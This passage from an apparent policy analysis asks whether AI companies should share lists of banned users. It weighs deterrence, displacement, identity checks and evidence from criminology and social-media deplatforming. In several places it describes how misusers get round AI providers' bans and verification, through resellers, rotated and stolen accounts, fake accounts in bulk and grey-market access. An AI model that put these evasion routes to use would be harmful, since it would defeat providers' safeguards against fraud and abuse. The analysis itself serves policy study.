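Other scams depend on AI much more heavily. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run most of the supposed singles on more than 20 dating apps, with roughly three AI personas for every real worker. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from these personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Without any AI provider, the studio would have had to hire far more people or make do with an open-weight model. But it bought its access through resellers and rotated accounts, so a list of banned accounts would have threatened it much less than a list of the people behind it. Criminals can also use someone else's account. One group of extortionists ran attacks for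 about three weeks on a key stolen from a victim, and banning the key would have punished the victim.

The person using the AI may not be free to stop, either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a different network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. Its users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't establish any individual's circumstances, but some of these workers may have been victims of trafficking. A trafficked worker can't respond to the threat of a ban, and if the ban list identified users by name, it would list the worker, and the boss would recruit someone else.

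People planning violence alone have little reason to fear losing their AI accounts. Anyone who intends to kill, and perhaps to die doing it, has already accepted far greater losses. For those who hope to survive, a lifelong AI ban adds almost nothing to decades in prison. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence and may ban a user's other accounts too, but its ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. A well-publicised threat could even backfire if it led people to hide their plans from the chatbot rather than abandon them, because the company would lose the conversations that might have alerted it.

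Casual rule-breakers are much easier to deter because they gain little from misuse and many of them need chatbots for work or study. They include people who, out of curiosity, try to trick a model into breaking its rules, and people who want a forbidden joke or picture. The companies' threat reports hardly cover these users because the reports focus on notable cases. If the gain is worth $2 and the other figures are as in the example, a one-year industry-wide ban deters them once the chance of detection exceeds 0.7%. For a one-year ban from a single company, the threshold is 3.3%, and a warning might be enough.

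The threat of an industry-wide ban would therefore be most effective on the people companies least need to deter. It would also lead some users who had broken no rules, such as novelists and security researchers, to stop using AI for legitimate work because they reasonably feared a mistaken ban. Companies wouldn't recognize this loss in their misuse figures, where the drop in flagged activity would look like an improvement.

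### Warnings to people about to break the law

The best online evidence on deterrence comes from services that customers pay, typically $10 to $20 a month, to knock a website or a rival gamer offline. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts telling young people in the UK who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), measured the adverts' effect by counting attacks on victims in each country, using a network of decoy machines that attackers unwittingly used. They set the British and American counts to 100 in June 2016 and compared their growth. In 2017 the trend lines had slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on British targets stopped growing.

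Collier and colleagues call this a clear and lasting reduction. "Lasting" overstates it, because attacks spiked in August 2018 and then began to grow again, within about two months of the campaign's end. The comparison is also observational, and it assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country. A British court sentenced a teenager over one of these services on 19 December 2017, just as the adverts were starting, which could also have reduced attacks. But the researchers associate that sentence with a fall lasting only about three weeks in the UK, while British growth stayed flat for around eight months, so the adverts more likely explain most of the flat period.

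Highly publicised court cases, by contrast, had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. This fits Nagin's conclusions fairly well. From news of a court sentence, potential customers learn how severely someone else was punished, usually the person running the service, whereas they see an advert while they are deciding whether to buy.

The NCA later tried to make detection seem more likely as well. It set up fake attack-for-hire sites. In March 2023 it revealed one of them by replacing the page with a notice that it had collected users' data and that police would contact them, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023). Anyone trying to buy an attack now had reason to suspect that the seller was a police officer. The agency has run another advertising campaign aimed at young people, which suggests that it considered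 the first worthwhile.

Researchers have also tested warnings on people looking for illegal sexual images. Advertising real child abuse material would be unethical, so Jeremy Prichard and colleagues in Australia built a decoy website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography and showed a warning to randomly chosen visitors. Those visitors were less likely to try to enter than visitors who saw no warning. Because the warnings were randomised, this is stronger evidence of cause than the results of the British adverts, but the visitors may have looked elsewhere, and people seeking images of child abuse may be harder to deter. On Pornhub in the UK, a warning and a chatbot appeared when people searched for terms associated with child abuse material. Such searches fell during the trial, but there was no randomised comparison, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed.

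An AI company could copy this cheaply by showing a warning when a request comes close to a serious violation. It could measure the effect by showing the warning to a random half of the users who make such requests. The customers of attack-for-hire services are often young and not very committed, so the results probably apply best to casual rule-breakers, and there is no reason to expect a warning to deter an intelligence officer.

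### Temporary and permanent bans

No AI company appears to have published a comparison of temporary and permanent bans, and good comparisons are hard to find for other online services. The closest evidence in Nagin's review concerns court fines. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski randomly assigned people who had not paid their fines to different kinds of pressure, and found that the imminent threat of jail made them much more likely to pay, an effect the researchers called the "miracle of the cells". Even a short jail term was enough, as long as it was unpleasant and very likely.

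Similarly, a short suspension that reliably followed a violation might deter misuse as well as a permanent ban that rarely followed one. The comparison is imperfect because a court knows who hasn't paid, while an AI company has to find its misusers first. A short suspension would also deter only users who want the account back, which includes someone who uses it for work but not a scammer with fifty others.

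Experiencing a penalty can also discourage a person from reoffending, which criminologists call specific deterrence. Nagin and two co-authors found that, compared with penalties such as probation, imprisonment either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it. This shows that harsher penalties don't reliably improve behaviour, but it is weak evidence about AI bans, since prison separates people from their families and jobs and a suspended chatbot account does not.

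Companies could answer part of the question by randomly giving first-time minor offenders either a one-week or a three-month suspension and comparing how often each group broke the rules after returning. Permanent bans would be harder to test, because a banned user has no later record unless the company catches them using another account.

### Higher stakes, or nothing left to lose

Supporters of an industry-wide ban can argue that it would give the vast majority of users, who have never been banned, more to lose. Their best evidence comes from California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offence instead. The groups were similar in age, race and time served. Those with two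 strikes had about 20% fewer arrests afterwards, which Helland and Tabarrok attributed to the threat of a third strike.

A very severe penalty can therefore deter some people. Helland and Tabarrok concluded that the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit, but this objection is weaker for AI bans, which cost far less than imprisoning someone for 25 years. The people in the study also knew what penalty they faced, because courts had already convicted them twice. Most chatbot users have had no such notice and may never read the rules. The nearest equivalent would be a final warning telling a user that the company has detected a violation and that another will lead to an industry-wide ban. This would increase both what the user stands to lose and how likely they think detection is, and it would aim the threat at people who have already broken the rules.

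Opponents can answer, largely correctly, that the threat does not deter someone whom every company has already banned, since L falls to zero. But to misuse these services again, that person must first get a new account, which they could then lose. The threat of losing it is trivial if replacing it takes a few minutes, but considerable if it takes a borrowed passport and a willing accomplice. The person may also still fear the police, since the criminal law applies with or without a ban.

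Whether an industry-wide ban would deter more misuse than it encourages depends on how many people are on the list and who they are. In Prescott and Rockoff's estimates, the deterrent benefit of public notification disappeared once registries grew large enough. A ban list could also lose its deterrent benefit if companies filled it with minor offenders, each of whom would have less reason to behave once banned. A ban with an end date would give them more reason to behave, because they would have the prospect of regaining access.

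An industry-wide ban also deters the worst misuse less if lesser violations carry the same penalty. Suppose asking for working malware and using it to extort a hospital both lead to a permanent ban from every AI service. A user who has already asked for the malware, and expects the company to notice, can't avoid the ban by stopping there. Companies that want to discourage the worst misuse need to reserve a heavier penalty for it, so they can't apply the industry-wide ban to everything they want to prevent.

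## Where excluded users go

A ban can stop people whom the threat of one didn't deter, but only if they can't do the same thing elsewhere. Evaluations of security measures against street crime have usually found that only some of the blocked crime moves. Banned AI users can probably move more easily than burglars, because opening an account with a competing chatbot takes a minute and an open-weight model can run where no company sees it.

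### Displacement and its opposite

Criminologists call this movement displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police, lists five forms, in which offenders change the place, time, target, method or type of crime. For a banned chatbot user, moving to a competitor's chatbot is most like changing place, while running an open-weight model on his own computer is more like changing method. A scammer who relied on the chatbot for translation might change targets to people who speak his language.

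Someone else can also take over from an offender who stops. The guide calls this replacement rather than displacement, but the distinction makes no difference to the victims. If a scam compound gives a banned worker's job to a colleague, victims still receive the compound's messages.

Displacement can still leave people better off. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 more next door, there are 50 fewer crimes overall. The guide calls displacement benign when the crime that moves does less harm than before, and malign when it does more. The opposite of displacement is a diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls in places the measure doesn't cover. This can happen because offenders overestimate how far the measure reaches. A user banned by one AI company might stay away from the others because he wrongly believes they share ban lists.

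### Evidence from street crime

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better security at cash machines. Many evaluators looked for several forms of displacement, so there were 572 checks in total. The counts below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

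| What might change | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The finding people often cite from the last row, that benefits spread as often as crime moves, holds only because of the first row. In the other 300 checks, evaluators found displacement 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. The result for place depends on distance, which matters much less online. Offenders prefer areas they know, and learning a new one takes effort and adds risk, but a person who has used one chatbot can use any of them.

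The 26% is the share of checks in which evaluators found any sign that crime had moved, however small, not the share of crime that moved. Only 13 of the studies had the data Guerette and Bowers needed to compare the crime that moved elsewhere with the crime prevented. In those studies, on average, less crime moved than the measures prevented.

Many of the evaluations had weak designs, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. Evaluators could also miss offenders who moved to a city the data didn't cover or switched to a crime that victims rarely report. This problem is extreme for AI companies because each sees only its own users.

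Most of these measures also make a crime harder for everyone, whereas a ban excludes one person and leaves the opportunity as it was. Sweden, for instance, greatly reduced cheque fraud by tightening identity checks, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes. A model that refuses to help anyone write malware would be a closer AI equivalent of the Swedish reform than a list of people who have asked for malware, and the displacement research supports that kind of measure more directly.

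A large experiment in Bogotá went against the general finding. In *Place Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) tested more intensive policing and better city services on individual streets. Crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to neighbouring streets, and the researchers could rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2% to 3%. They found weaker evidence that murders and rapes fell by about 5% across the city. They suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion.

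The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly expects career criminals and people who offend for money to look for alternatives, while opportunists tend to give up. Among AI misusers, scammers would therefore move to another provider, and the merely curious would mostly stop.

### Housing restrictions on registrants

Laws that keep registrants from living near schools and parks are the part of the registry system most like a ban. In *Does Residential Proximity Matter?*, Duwe, Donnay and Tewksbury examined 224 sex offences in Minnesota, committed by people who had left prison between 1990 and 2002 and returned for the new offence before 2006. They concluded that a residency law would probably not have deterred any of them.

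Duwe and colleagues found only 79 cases in which the offender had made direct contact with the victim, and in 28 of those he did so within a mile of his home. The victim was a juvenile in 16 of the 28, but none of those 16 offenders made contact near a school, park or other place that the law would have protected. They typically used a ruse to reach their victims, most of whom were neighbours. Displacement is hardly an issue here, because the law would have blocked a route that these men weren't using. An AI ban would be just as ineffective against someone whose crime doesn't depend on AI. However, the study applied a hypothetical law to old cases, so it couldn't show how people behave under a real one.

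In November 2006, California voters approved Proposition 83, which barred registered sex offenders from living within 2,000 feet of a school or park. The state consistently enforced the rule only against people on parole. The number of parolees who registered as transient, meaning without a fixed address, rose from 88 in November 2006 to 1,056 in June 2008, according to the California Sex Offender Management Board (2008). (The board calls this an increase of "over 800%", but it is 1,100%.) Among all registrants, the number of transients rose from 2,050 in June 2007 to 3,267 in August 2008. Local ordinances and a worsening economy may have contributed, but a twelvefold rise in the one group that faced consistent enforcement is hard to explain without the law.

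The law thus moved people out of homes where the police could find them. The National Institute of Justice warns that such restrictions may increase reoffending by making it harder to find housing and settle down. CBS News described a 2016 study in which transient people made up about 6% of California's registrants but accounted for 19% of new sex-crime arrests among registrants on probation and a third among those on parole. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because parolees are more often homeless than other registrants. In 2008, parolees were about 15% of all registrants but nearly a third of the transient ones. People who become homeless may also have already been more likely to reoffend. But even if homelessness caused no new crimes, the state had made some of its highest-risk registrants harder to supervise.

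### Closed forums and removed accounts

Social media companies have excluded people on a much larger scale, and researchers can often see what those people post afterwards. In 2015, Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) compiled lists of hateful words characteristic of the two forums. They then compared about 25,000 people who had posted in the forums that year with similar users from elsewhere on Reddit.

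More of the accounts than expected became inactive, and those that stayed active used at least 80% less hate speech. Forums that received many of the displaced users saw no significant increase in hate speech. The researchers acknowledge that some of the behaviour may have moved to other websites, which they didn't measure.

The 80% figure probably overstates how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier analysis included posts in the banned forums themselves. A person who used slurs only in r/CoonTown would appear to have reformed once it closed, even if he behaved the same as before everywhere else. They studied a later round of closures, in June 2020, when Reddit shut about 2,000 forums. Counting only comments outside the banned forums, they found that affected users posted about 20% fewer slurs there. The most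 active users of the banned forums commented 10% more on the rest of Reddit than before, so they had moved within the site.

Both rounds of closures left users free to stay on Reddit. They lost communities where their friends approved of hatred and moved to others where strangers did not, which may be why they expressed less of it. A user banned from an AI service has no such community, and switching to another chatbot won't expose him to more disapproval.

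Other communities left Reddit altogether. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and their own looks for their lack of a partner. Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Both groups moved to websites of their own. The researchers fitted one line to activity in the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, then measured the jump between the two lines.

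| Change at the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| Active users per day | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Newcomers per day | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |

Each percentage is the drop relative to the average before the move. Two exceed 100% because r/Incels had been growing, so its level just before the ban was well above its average.

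Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched some users of the old forums to accounts on the new sites by username. These users typically posted less after the move, by about 43% in the Trump group and 31% among the incels. Average posts per person were still higher on the new sites because the most active members were the most likely to move.

However, the Trump group became nastier. Among posts that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as highly toxic rose by 42%. If the same was true of all its posts, the number of toxic posts still fell by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 ≈ 0.64). Posting on the new site then grew fast enough that, on the fitted lines, it would have caught up with the old trend in about four months. That growth seems to have come from the protests after George Floyd's murder, because it disappears when the researchers leave out the period after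 24 May.

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. This is a closer parallel to AI bans, because the company excluded people rather than closing forums. McCabe, Lazer and colleagues studied the effects in a 2024 *Nature* article, using a panel of 599,686 American users. Twitter had removed 1,361 of them, who had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*.

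Misinformation on Twitter fell after the removals, partly because the removed accounts' followers also shared less of it. UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024) reports that before the attack, these followers had shared links to misinformation sites more often than the rest of the panel. Afterwards they shared them less often. This looks like a diffusion of benefits, which makes sense because people can't retweet an account that no longer exists.

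The researchers could not reliably estimate the size of the effect because the riot and its news coverage also changed what people posted. They measured only Twitter. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the Reddit migration study, told Miller and Hendrix for *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (2024) that misinformation may have increased on other platforms by as much as it fell on Twitter.

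*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compared Gettr users who had been banned from Twitter with similar Gettr users who still had Twitter accounts. The banned users were more active on Gettr, a smaller network popular on the right, and stayed longer. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 well-known people and found that the public looked them up less on Google and Wikipedia, a measure that doesn't depend on where they post. A ban can therefore make someone more committed to a fringe network while greatly reducing the number of people they reach.

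This benefit depends on the user losing an audience. A propagandist who moves to a small social network leaves most of his followers behind and so does less harm. But someone who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails doesn't need followers, and can still email the same victims after switching chatbots. The social media studies are therefore likely to understate how much harm a banned AI user could do after moving.

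### Takedowns of attack-for-hire services

Like AI misusers, the customers of attack-for-hire websites have no audience. They want a tool, and many rival sites sell it. Police usually close the sites rather than exclude the customers, but the customers still have to decide whether to look for another supplier.

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of these services, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues had monitored the market every week before the seizures, and they ran the page to which the police redirected visitors. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) combines these records with four sources of data on attacks.

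Twenty-five of the 48 services came back, half of them within 19 hours, mostly at almost identical addresses. But the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, then returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. When the police seized 11 services in May 2023, nine of them for the second time, all 11 came back and the number of attacks hardly changed.

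Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the true effect of the first wave may have been even smaller. The seized services never regained most of their visitors, but the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new services took the customers, or that the customers found other ways to attack. At least a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the police page had visited more than one seized site, so many customers already knew where else to go. Evaluators who looked only at the seized services would have judged the operation a lasting success, and those who stopped after a month would have found little displacement.

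An earlier operation had a similar result. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, found that attack traffic fell only temporarily after the FBI seized 15 sites in December 2018. Police seized another 53 web addresses in 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in April.

The takedowns did have some lasting effects. Twenty-three of the first 48 services never returned, and at least two of their operators tried to sell the business or find legal work. Users of a popular hacking forum also became more worried about arrest. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that it would be a win if these sites stopped being casual tools for teenagers and served only committed criminals. A shared AI ban could reasonably aim for the same result. It would leave companies with fewer casual misusers to investigate, though it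 would not stop the people who do most of the harm.

### Other companies and open-weight models

A banned AI user's easiest option is to switch to a company outside the scheme. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum all refused the same people, those people could still use xAI's Grok or a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek. They could also buy access from a reseller, as the Chinese dating-app studio did with Claude. A company that stays out gains the customers the others turn away, so it has little commercial reason to join unless those customers cost it more than they pay.

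Open-weight models are a more serious gap, because no agreement between companies can close it. Once someone has downloaded a model's files, the developer can't take them back or see how they are used. But many people use these models through a hosting company, which runs the models for them and could refuse a customer like any other provider. Only those who run a model on their own machines are out of reach. Small models run on a good laptop, while the largest need expensive hardware and some skill, which would put off most casual users but not an intelligence service.

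In December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. How much this lag matters depends on the misuse. Models have been able to write a convincing phishing email for years, so a scammer who switches to an open-weight model loses almost nothing. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software would lose much more. But after the lag, they can download a model about as good as the one they lost, without needing an account. A ban from closed models, whatever its intended length, therefore works partly as a delay.

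Some misusers in the companies' threat reports, including Mali's intelligence service and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, already had local models alongside the closed ones, so a ban would not have delayed them much. Neither case shows anyone turning to an open-weight model because of a ban. But a company would rarely see a banned user make the switch, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

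Moving can also make a person more dangerous. A user planning violence on a commercial chatbot leaves conversations that a reviewer might read, and the chatbot may refuse to help or may suggest a helpline. If he switches to an open-weight model running at home, no reviewer sees his conversations, and he can retrain the model to refuse less. The ban would then make him harder to watch, as happened with California's transient parolees.

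### How much misuse a ban list would prevent

A simple formula combines these considerations:

net reduction = s × b × (1 − d × r)

Here s is the share of all harmful misuse that listed people would otherwise commit, and b is the share of their misuse that the ban blocks. Of the blocked misuse, d is the share that moves elsewhere, and r is how harmful it is there compared with before, so an r of 0.8 means it does 80% as much harm.

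Suppose listed people are responsible for 5% of misuse, the ban blocks 60% of their misuse, half of what is blocked moves elsewhere, and the misuse that moves is 80% as harmful as before. The reduction in harm is 0.05 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.018, or 1.8%. The table varies these inputs, and all the input values, here and in the table, are invented.

| Case | s | b | d | r | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
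| Starting example | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8% |
| Listed people commit half of all misuse | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| Nothing moves | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 | – | 3% |
| Most of it moves | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Most of it moves and becomes worse | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.2% |

With s at 5%, even a scheme that eliminated displacement would prevent only 3% of misuse. The larger limit on ban lists may be that most misuse comes from people who were never on them, rather than displacement, which critics usually cite. A ban can also do net harm, as in the last row. This happens whenever d × r is greater than 1, which requires the misuse to become more harmful after it moves.

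None of the four inputs is known for AI. Figures for s from other fields differ widely. People with an earlier conviction accounted for about 4% of New York's arrests for registrable sex offences, while the accounts that Twitter removed had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation. Twitter could target the accounts that had already posted the most. AI companies could do something similar with persistent scammers, but not with someone who misuses a chatbot once. The value of b depends largely on whether companies recognise banned people who open new accounts.

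Values for d and r are even harder to find. In the r/The_Donald migration, d × r was roughly 0.64 counting toxic posts, and for r/Incels it was about 0.27. After the attack-for-hire takedowns, it rose to about 1 within six weeks. The attack-for-hire figure is probably the best guide to scammers and other people who want a tool and will pay for it.

The value of d also depends on whether one counts people or harm. Suppose that 90% of listed people are casual misusers who do 20% of the harm, and a fifth of them move elsewhere. The other 10% do 80% of the harm, and nine in ten of them move. A survey of banned users would find that only 27% had moved, but if they do as much harm as before, they account for 76% of the original harm.

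The formula leaves out the effect on people who aren't listed. In the starting example, they commit 95% of misuse, so if the list deterred 2% of that, it would prevent another 1.9% of all misuse, slightly more than the bans prevent. This deterrent effect is uncertain, but a short, well-publicised list might prevent more misuse by deterring unlisted people than by excluding those on it.

AI companies could measure part of d before they refuse anyone. Under strict privacy rules, two companies could compare identifiers for a sample of banned users and count how many had an active account with the other company three months later and had broken its rules. The count would be a minimum because it would miss people who changed their details, moved to a company outside the trial or downloaded a model. If that minimum were high, a shared ban could block many banned users from misusing a second company's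 service, though they might then move to open-weight models.

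## Identity checks and the return of banned users

A company enforces a ban by blocking a detail that identifies the person, such as an email address or a passport, and the ban works for as long as the person has to use that detail. Details that are harder to replace make bans harder to evade, but they also reveal more about the person, and the company has to collect them from users who have never broken a rule.

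### What a ban attaches to

| Detail | What it takes to replace | What the user gives up | How well it picks out one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | A few minutes | Very little | Poorly, since one person can have dozens |
| Telephone number | A little money | A number that friends and banks also use | Fairly well, until the network gives the number to someone else |
| Payment card | A new card | A name and a link to other purchases | Fairly well, but families share cards and free users don't supply one |
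| Device | The price of a phone or computer | A record of the equipment they use | Fairly well, until they sell it |
| Identity document | Another person's help, or a forgery | Legal name, date of birth, often citizenship | Well, though some people hold several |
| Face | Normally impossible | A measurement they can't change after a leak | Well against one photograph, less well against a long list |

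Checking an email address costs a company almost nothing, but checking an identity document costs more. At an assumed $1 each, document checks for a billion users would cost $1 billion, so companies tend to check only some users' documents.

A document check catches a banned user only if the company kept some record of his identity from the first account and compares the new document with it. Software can confirm that a passport is genuine and that its photograph matches the person holding it, but a banned user with a valid passport will pass both tests. If he never verified the first account, the company has no identity record to compare with the new document.

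Searching for a new customer's face in a list of banned users produces far more false matches than checking it against one passport photograph. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a single passport check will almost never produce a false match. But if a company compares each new customer with 100,000 banned faces, about one innocent customer in ten will match somebody. A shared list would be longer than any one company's, so companies would need more accurate software to keep the number of false matches the same.

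### Returning editors on Wikipedia

The best data on people who return after a ban comes from Wikipedia, where an editor needs little more than a username. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) started with the site's records of people whom moderators had caught running several accounts. They looked for cases where someone was banned, opened another account and was banned again. They found 32,661 such returns, an average of almost four for each of 8,551 people or organisations, and analysed the first return by each.

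The median evader opened the new account 4 days and 20 hours after the ban, though some waited a year or more. The new account lasted a median of 3.5 days, compared with 18 for the first. But in 32% of cases the second account lasted longer than the first. The evaders in these cases swore slightly less than before and chose usernames less like their old ones, but kept editing many of the same articles.

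Users who later evaded their bans had been more careful from the start. They typically made 15 edits before moderators stopped them, while other banned users made three edits and lasted four hours. Future evaders also used fewer swear words and sexual terms, so a company that judged the risk of return by how offensive someone had been would watch the wrong people.

Niverthi and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to spot evaders. They report the results as an AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen non-evader. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

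| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a banned user will return | 0.78 |
| Tell an evader from a harmless newcomer after three edits | 0.85 |
| Tell an evader from another malicious user at the time of a ban | 0.90 |

In another test, researchers gave a model the account of a known ban evader and asked it to find that person's earlier account among a set of candidates. The model nearly always ranked the right account first.

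These results are good, but an AUC of 0.85 isn't high enough for automatic bans. If the model's scores for each group follow the usual bell curves, it could catch about 78% of evaders while wrongly flagging 25% of harmless newcomers. The test data had 57 harmless newcomers for every evader, so only about one in 20 flagged users would be an evader. A moderator could use the model to decide whom to look at first, roughly as Niverthi and colleagues propose.

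The data cover only ban evaders who misbehaved again and got caught. The study's design excludes anyone who returned and edited quietly, so it can't show what share of banned people come back or how many of them reform. The excluded group may be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit statistics according to which the site's moderators identify only 10% of evaders.

AI companies see far more of each user's writing than Wikipedia does, so they could probably recognise returning users more accurately. Antipov (2026), in *Цифровое досье вместо паспорта. Как Claude может вычислять россиян*, reports that staff at the Russian company MWS AI suggested Anthropic may already do this, because it has quickly banned some people's replacement accounts. Anthropic collects internet addresses, device details, time zones and other identifiers, and its privacy policy allows it to use personal data to detect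 abuse. But as Antipov notes, there is no public confirmation that it uses the content of conversations to recognise people it has banned, and the technical data alone could explain the quick bans. If companies did compare conversations to find a few evaders, they would also be analysing what everyone else had written about their work, health and families.

### Whether evasion is a sign of danger

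A company that catches someone evading a ban may reasonably suspect that the person intends further misuse. Offender registries offer a partial test of this suspicion, because registrants who don't keep their details current are also avoiding a system meant to track them. Prosecutors often treat this as a warning sign.

*Failure to Register as a Sex Offender* (Levenson, Letourneau and colleagues, 2010) examined 2,970 registrants in South Carolina. About 11% of those who had failed to register went on to commit a recorded sexual offence, compared with 9% of those who had complied. The difference was not statistically significant. Only about 300 people had failed to register, so their true rate could be anywhere from about two percentage points lower to about six points higher than the rate for those who had complied.

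*The Effects of Failure to Register on Sex Offender Recidivism* (Duwe and Donnay, 2010) followed 1,561 people released from prison in Minnesota. A conviction for failing to register did not predict new sexual offences, but it did predict further convictions for failing to register. Washington State's public policy institute, however, found in 2006 that people with such a conviction had a higher rate of new sexual offences than other registrants, about 4% against 3%. The two groups may differ in age and criminal history, so this gap doesn't show that failing to register is itself very informative about the risk of new sexual offences.

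The evidence therefore supports treating a missed registration as a weak sign of danger at most, partly because people miss registrations for many innocent reasons, including homelessness, confusing rules and forgetfulness. Ban evasion could be more informative because opening a second chatbot account is deliberate. But people can also have ordinary motives for returning. Some need the service for work, and others, like the Facebook users who wrote to the Oversight Board, think the first ban was a mistake and can't find anyone to report it to. A person's behavior on the new account is better evidence of danger than the fact that they opened it.

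A company that has banned someone over violence, as OpenAI had in the Tumbler Ridge case, is justified in looking more closely if that person returns, even if most people who evade bans are harmless.

### Fake accounts in bulk

Wikipedia's evaders mostly replaced one account with another, but commercial operators work on a larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model, an average of about 670 each.

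The developers got in through services that resell access to AI models. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Anthropic traced the campaigns to the developers through internet addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It could not have found the pattern by looking at any single account. This is a good reason for companies to share signals. It is also a reason to investigate networks, since a list of 24,000 defunct accounts is of little use.

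Anthropic said that it had tightened verification for the account types that fraudsters exploited most often, such as education and start-up accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic then told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used another 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, for nearly 29 million exchanges. Those figures cover only what Anthropic detected, so the increase could reflect better detection as well as more copying, but in either case the tighter checks had not made fake accounts scarce.

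Individuals buy such access too. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who resell access to customers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) reports that middlemen in Russia constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts. Its headline gives an upper estimate of $2.3 billion for Anthropic's income from this grey market. If the true figure is even a fraction of that, stricter enforcement means losing paying customers.

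Most of these buyers are presumably not dangerous. They want a chatbot that isn't sold where they live. But their demand supports a market that banned scammers can also use. Fraudsters operate in this market too, and Belyi (2026), in *Код вне доступа*, reports that Russians overpay for accounts that may not work. This unreliability makes bans somewhat harder to evade, because casual buyers may give up after a bad purchase, though determined ones will try again.

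### Identity verification at Anthropic

Anthropic checks documents through Persona, a San Francisco company. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. The process usually takes less than five minutes. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

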